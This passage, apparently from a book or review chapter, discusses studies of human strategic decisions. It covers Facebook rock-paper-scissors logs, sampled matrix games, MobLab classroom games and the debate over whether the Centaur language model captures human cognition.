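For Sea Hero Quest, researchers could measure selection by inviting a random sample of a country's adults to play a few levels on identical tablets. They could then compare the sample's scores with those of volunteers of the same age and gender to see how unusual the volunteers were. They would probably have to pay the invited group, and Skill Lab shows that paid players can behave differently from volunteers. To see how much the incentive matters, they could offer half of the group a fixed fee and the other half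 a bonus for good scores.

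## Strategic choice: rock-paper-scissors on Facebook and designed matrix games

The best route in Sea Hero Quest doesn't depend on what other players do, but in many everyday decisions, such as setting a price or bidding in an auction, the best choice depends on what someone else chooses at the same time. One large study of such choices used the records of a Facebook game that people played for fun. For another large study, researchers generated thousands of small games and paid people to play them.

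### Nash equilibrium and levels of reasoning

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose a throw at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, paper beats rock, and identical throws tie. If a player throws rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, an opponent can exploit this by throwing paper, which will win more often than it loses. A player can avoid being exploited only by choosing at random, with each throw equally likely.

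When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A player who follows the equilibrium in this game breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who throws rock every time and would be easy to beat.

Level-k reasoning is a theory of how people play when they don't reach an equilibrium. A level-0 player chooses without considering what the opponent is likely to do. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent and picks the best reply, a level-2 player does the same for a level-1 opponent, and so on. If a player has mostly thrown rock, a level-1 opponent who knows this will throw paper. If the player expects this and throws scissors, they are reasoning at level 2.

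### What the Facebook players could see

Batzilis, Jaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, studied Roshambull, a rock-paper-scissors game that Red Bull sponsored on Facebook in 2007. Their data cover all 2.6 million matches from the game's first twelve weeks. Players could challenge a specific person or let the software find an opponent, and the first to win two throws won the match.

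Before each match, the game showed each player a "scouting sheet" on the opponent. It gave the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the opponent's past throws, both for first throws and overall, along with every throw from their last five matches and their wins and losses. It did not show the player's own history. The researchers could reconstruct the main contents of each sheet from the log, so they knew much of what a player knew when choosing, which is rare in game data.

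Players used the sheet, although it would have been useless if everyone had followed the Nash equilibrium, because past throws would not have helped to predict the next one. This table shows their first throws, grouped by how often the opponent had opened with rock.

| Opponent's past first throws that were rock | Player throws paper | Player throws rock | Player throws scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
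| Under 25% | 27% | 36% | 37% |
| 33⅓% to 37% | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| Over 42% | 47% | 30% | 23% |

The researchers analysed only first throws, because later ones may also depend on what has just happened in the match. They tested each of the 7,758 players with at least 100 matches separately. The opponent's record had a statistically significant effect for 47% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

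Yet for 82% of these players, the overall proportions of rock, paper and scissors on first throws were not detectably different from one third each. A player who throws paper against opponents who favour rock, and scissors against those who favour paper, can use each throw equally often overall and still be predictable in every match. Counting throws alone would have made most of these players appear to be playing the equilibrium strategy.

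Someone who made the best reply to these predictable throws would have won 41.7% of the time and lost 27.4%, or about 14 more wins than losses per 100 throws. The frequent players won 34.7% and lost 33.2%, or 1.5 more wins than losses per 100. To do much better, they would have had to remember their own records, since those determined how opponents replied.

### Which strategies fitted

Batzilis and colleagues adapted level-k theory to this game. A level-0 player ignores the record of past throws, and a level-1 player plays the best reply to the opponent's past first throws. A level-2 player expects the opponent to reason like a level-1 player and plays the best reply to the throw that such an opponent would choose.

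A throw can match a strategy by accident, so the researchers compared how often a player chose a throw when it fit the strategy and when it didn't. If a player throws rock 45% of the time when it is the level-1 choice and 27% of the time otherwise, the difference of 18 percentage points is roughly the share of throws that come from level-1 reasoning.

On average, 74% of the frequent players' throws fitted level 0, 18.5% level 1 and 7.7% level 2. Most players mixed levels. The 74% is easy to misread because level 0 includes throws by players who deliberately randomised, never looked at the sheet or used a strategy that the model leaves out.

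The estimated share of level 2 play is probably too high. Estimated shares cannot fall below zero, so chance errors tend to raise their average. In the raw data, players chose the level 2 throw slightly less often than they would have by playing at random. Yet a player who always followed level 2 would have won 42.7% of throws and lost 27.7%, compared with 35.1% and 32.6% for level 1.

The researchers attribute this to the game not showing players their own history. Everyone had the same kind of sheet, so we can't tell from the log whether players were unable to think two steps ahead or lacked the information to do so. The developers could have found out by showing a random half of players their own records.

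Even the level-1 players seem to have used a shortcut. Suppose an opponent has opened with rock 40% of the time, scissors 38% and paper 22%.

| Reply | Wins | Loses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 38% | 22% | +16 |
| Paper | 40% | 38% | +2 |
| Scissors | 22% | 40% | −18 |

The best reply is rock, but a player who only wants to beat the opponent's most common throw will choose paper. Batzilis and colleagues called this the naive version of level 1. The naive version fitted best for 85% of the players whose choices clearly favoured one of three versions of the theory.

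They also tested an alternative model, quantal response, in which the chance of choosing a throw rises smoothly with its expected payoff. The standard level-1 model was clearly better for 18% of players and quantal response for another 18%. For the remaining two-thirds, even 100 or more matches per person were not enough to tell the two models apart.

### Who kept playing

The median player played five matches. About 2% of players played frequently, and they made 29% of the first throws. The estimates for individuals cover only these players. The log does not record age, gender or friendship, and someone who challenged a friend may have known about habits that were not on the sheet. The researchers removed pairs in which one player won implausibly often, because some people may have lost on purpose to improve a friend's record.

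Frequent players used the sheet more, which may be because they learned with practice or because people who understood it enjoyed the game more and kept playing. When an opponent's past share of scissors was one standard deviation higher, less frequent players threw rock 4.2 percentage points more often. Frequent players did so 6.9 points more often during roughly their first 100 matches and 9.4 points more often afterwards. About half of the eventual gap between the groups therefore existed before the frequent players had become very experienced. The later rise may also be partly selection, because matches after the hundredth come disproportionately from those who played most.

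An experiment with programmed opponents avoids some of these problems. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 129,087 choices that 411 people made in 300-round games against computer opponents. Each opponent followed a rule that a perfect player could exploit, so the researchers knew how well people could have done. People won far more often than chance against simple rules, but hardly more often than chance against the most complex ones.

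Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that predict people's throws. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs to improve their score. The simplest program that predicted well has two parts. One learns which throws have worked well after each combination of previous throws, and the other counts how often the opponent has played each throw.

The counting resembles level-1 play on Facebook. Players there may have relied on frequencies because the sheet displayed them, but participants in this experiment saw only each round's result and a tally of progress. The similarity suggests that people count an opponent's throws without being prompted. Wang and colleagues offer the program only as a hypothesis about how people choose.

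### Sampling games instead of finding them

The Facebook log covers one game, so it can't show whether people reason the same way in others. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, studied matrix games, in which a small table gives both players' payoffs for every combination of choices. Here is an invented example:

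| | Bob chooses C | Bob chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses A | Ann 40, Bob 10 | Ann 10, Bob 30 |
| Ann chooses B | Ann 20, Bob 15 | Ann 20, Bob 25 |

At level 1, Ann treats Bob's choices as equally likely. A then earns her an average of 25 points and B earns 20, so she chooses A. At level 2, she notices that Bob does better with D whatever she does, so she chooses B. B and D are the Nash equilibrium. But Ann might also choose B at level 1 because she dislikes risk and B guarantees her 20 points. One game cannot separate these explanations, but a varied set includes games where they lead to different choices.

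When two players each have two choices and payoffs are whole numbers from 1 to 50, there are 50⁸ possible games, or about 39 trillion. Zhu and colleagues drew payoffs at random and sorted the games into 142 types by how each player would rank the outcomes. In most types, at least one player has a choice that is better whatever the other does, so they took only 3 or 8 examples of each of these types, and 22 of each type in which neither player has such a choice. These harder games make up an eighth of the types but about a third of the sample. A game log, by contrast, contains the games people choose to play, in the proportions they play them.

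The final set had 1,208 games, or 2,416 decision problems when each player's side is counted separately. In December 2023, 4,673 Americans on the recruitment site Prolific each faced 20 of these problems, making 93,460 decisions in total. They met a new opponent each time and learned no results until the end, so the data show first reactions rather than learning. The researchers assigned the games at random, so differences in how people played two games cannot come from different kinds of people choosing to play them.

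### What the standard theories missed

Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from the eight payoffs alone, what share of people would make each choice. Like the four-in-a-row team, they used the network as a benchmark, scoring each theory by its completeness, here its improvement over random guessing as a share of the network's.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
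| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with a network setting the noise for each game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with a network setting the mixture and the noise | 97% |

In these models, noise means that people don't always pick the option they value more. The chance of choosing A is

chance of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × (value of A − value of B)))

where η measures how precisely a person responds to the difference. In the example, level-1 Ann values A at 25 and B at 20. She chooses A 73% of the time if η is 0.2, but only 56% if η is 0.05. The standard models use the same η in every game. Letting a second network choose it for each game closed most of the remaining gap, which suggests that people respond more precisely in some games than in others.

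To identify those games, the researchers looked for features of the payoff table associated with low precision and combined them into an index of complexity. A game's score depends on, for example, how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium requires, whether the equilibrium is also the best outcome for the players, how hard the options are to trade off and how unequal the payoffs are. Anyone can calculate the index from the payoff table, without the network.

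They then ran a preregistered experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people. In games with a higher index, people took longer to decide (correlation 0.23) and were less sure that they had chosen well (0.24). Their choices also depended less on the estimated payoffs. The index therefore captures some of what makes a game difficult, but correlations of this size explain only about 5% or 6% of the variation between games in decision time and confidence. The 97% in the table is the result for the model that uses networks, not for the readable index.

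Low precision may also have causes other than difficulty. These models assume that people value only their own points. Suppose one option gives each player 30 points and the other gives the chooser 32 and the opponent 2, whatever the opponent does. If half the participants choose the equal split out of fairness, the model can fit their choices only as imprecision. The inequality would then raise the complexity index, although nobody found the game hard. Response times don't rule this out, because people might also hesitate longer over such a choice.

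The stakes were also tiny. Only one of the 20 games counted for the bonus, so a choice worth 5 more points, or 5 cents if that game counted, earned an extra quarter of a cent on average. Some of the noise may therefore reflect indifference.

The two studies cover different kinds of games. Zhu and colleagues used only games with an equilibrium in which each player makes one definite choice, and rock-paper-scissors has no such equilibrium. The poor result for Nash in the matrix games is therefore not evidence about whether people can randomise. The Facebook log can also record more choices from one person than the 20 each person made in the matrix games. This matters because Batzilis and colleagues found that most people mix levels of reasoning, and they question experiments that assign a person to one level after a few choices.

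### Choices from the classroom

A third source of data lies between a log and a planned experiment. Teachers use the website MobLab to run standard economic games with their classes, and the site keeps the results. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) analysed 119,147 choices from these games, made by 78,657 people in more than 35 countries between 2014 and 2026.

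In one of the games, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. The average pick was 32 and the median was 28, which looks like one or two steps of reasoning. But an average can mislead, because a class in which half the students picked 50 and half picked 14 would also average 32.

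The participants were mostly university students, and many were not paid according to their choices. Their teachers decided which games they played and when. A student who has just heard a lecture on Nash equilibrium may choose differently from someone who has never heard of it. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work in which results from the site broadly agreed with laboratory experiments. That is reassuring about classrooms as a setting, but many laboratory participants are students too, so the agreement may not extend to other people.

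Jackson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a measuring instrument. They had it play each game as a player with a given description, such as "Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", and looked for the descriptions that best reproduced human choices. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to closely match the distribution of choices in most games.

The test of individuals used the 1,734 people who had played at least five game roles, 2% of the total. A description chosen from a person's other games predicted their choice in the remaining one with an error 11% larger than that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in that game. Predicting with a randomly chosen person's choice gave an error 43% larger than the model's.

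The descriptions are therefore useful for prediction but may not describe people's motives. Invented traits, such as fondness for the smell of old books, also improved the fit to individuals, though adding more of them soon stopped helping. Changing any trait makes the language model vary its choices, which gives the researchers more patterns to match. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not show what people were thinking.

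### Does Centaur follow the task?

The same question is central to a dispute over Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama, a general language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a text dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did, and it also worked on some new tasks. The paper's title makes the larger claim that the model captures human cognition.

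Critics replied that Centaur might be exploiting patterns in the responses. If someone in an experiment repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time without any information about the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes two tests of this possibility. Xie and Zhu reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when it was given only a person's earlier choices, and Liu and Ding reported the same when they removed the task instructions. Each test covered only four experiments.

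Oh and Gobet trained smaller models on the same data and ran broader tests. They gave eight of these models prompts with different parts missing and measured how much of what the models had learned survived in 27 experiments:

information kept = (loss from guessing − loss with parts missing) / (loss from guessing − loss with the full prompt)

Loss is the negative of the log score, so lower is better. With two options, guessing has a loss of 0.69. If a model's loss is 0.50 with the full prompt and 0.60 with parts missing, it has kept 0.09/0.19, or about half, of its improvement over guessing.

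| What the models saw | Information kept |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Bare instructions, with details of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Bare instructions and past choices only | −0.26 |

A masked prompt might mention "some points" instead of the number a person had won. A negative value means the model did worse than guessing because it was confidently wrong. Oh and Gobet confirmed that removing the instructions makes little difference. They also found that choice history alone worked well in the two tasks that overlapped with Xie and Zhu's, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

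These results are good evidence that the models normally use what participants saw and were told, but weaker evidence that past choices contain too little information to predict the next one. The models were trained on complete prompts, and an unfamiliar prompt can worsen a model's predictions even if the missing words were unnecessary. A fairer test would train a new model on past choices alone and compare its accuracy with the full model's. The tests also used the smaller models, so they address the criticism of Centaur only indirectly.

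Another check tested whether the order of earlier trials affected the models' predictions. Shuffling those trials hardly changed the predictions in an experiment where people judged which of three objects was the odd one out and the sets were unrelated. It did change them in an experiment where people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, with each offer depending on the previous answer. A model that follows the task should produce both results, but they come from only two experiments.

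### What the smaller models can and cannot predict

Oh and Gobet's models had between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. With enough freedom to change during training, a model with 600 million parameters matched the researchers' reproduction of Centaur at predicting new participants in the familiar experiments. Size made little difference in those experiments, with average loss ranging only from 0.509 to 0.537 across eight comparable models.

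On 18 experiments that were not in the training data, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best general language model not trained on Psych-101. Training on 160 experiments made the models good at those experiments, but on new ones they were often no better than a larger model without that training.

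Oh and Gobet therefore propose using their models as benchmarks for how predictable people are in a given experiment, not as theories of cognition, and only for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on. This claim is narrower than the one in the title of Binz and colleagues' paper, and the evidence supports it better.

Designed games would allow harder tests. Researchers could train a model only on matrix games in which one option is better whatever the other player does, then test its predictions in games where the best option depends on the other player's choice. They could also change a single payoff so that the equilibrium moves from one option to the other, and check whether the model's prediction shifts by as much as people's choices do. A model that had mainly learned response habits would probably fail to predict the shift, because the participants' earlier choices would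 look the same in both versions.
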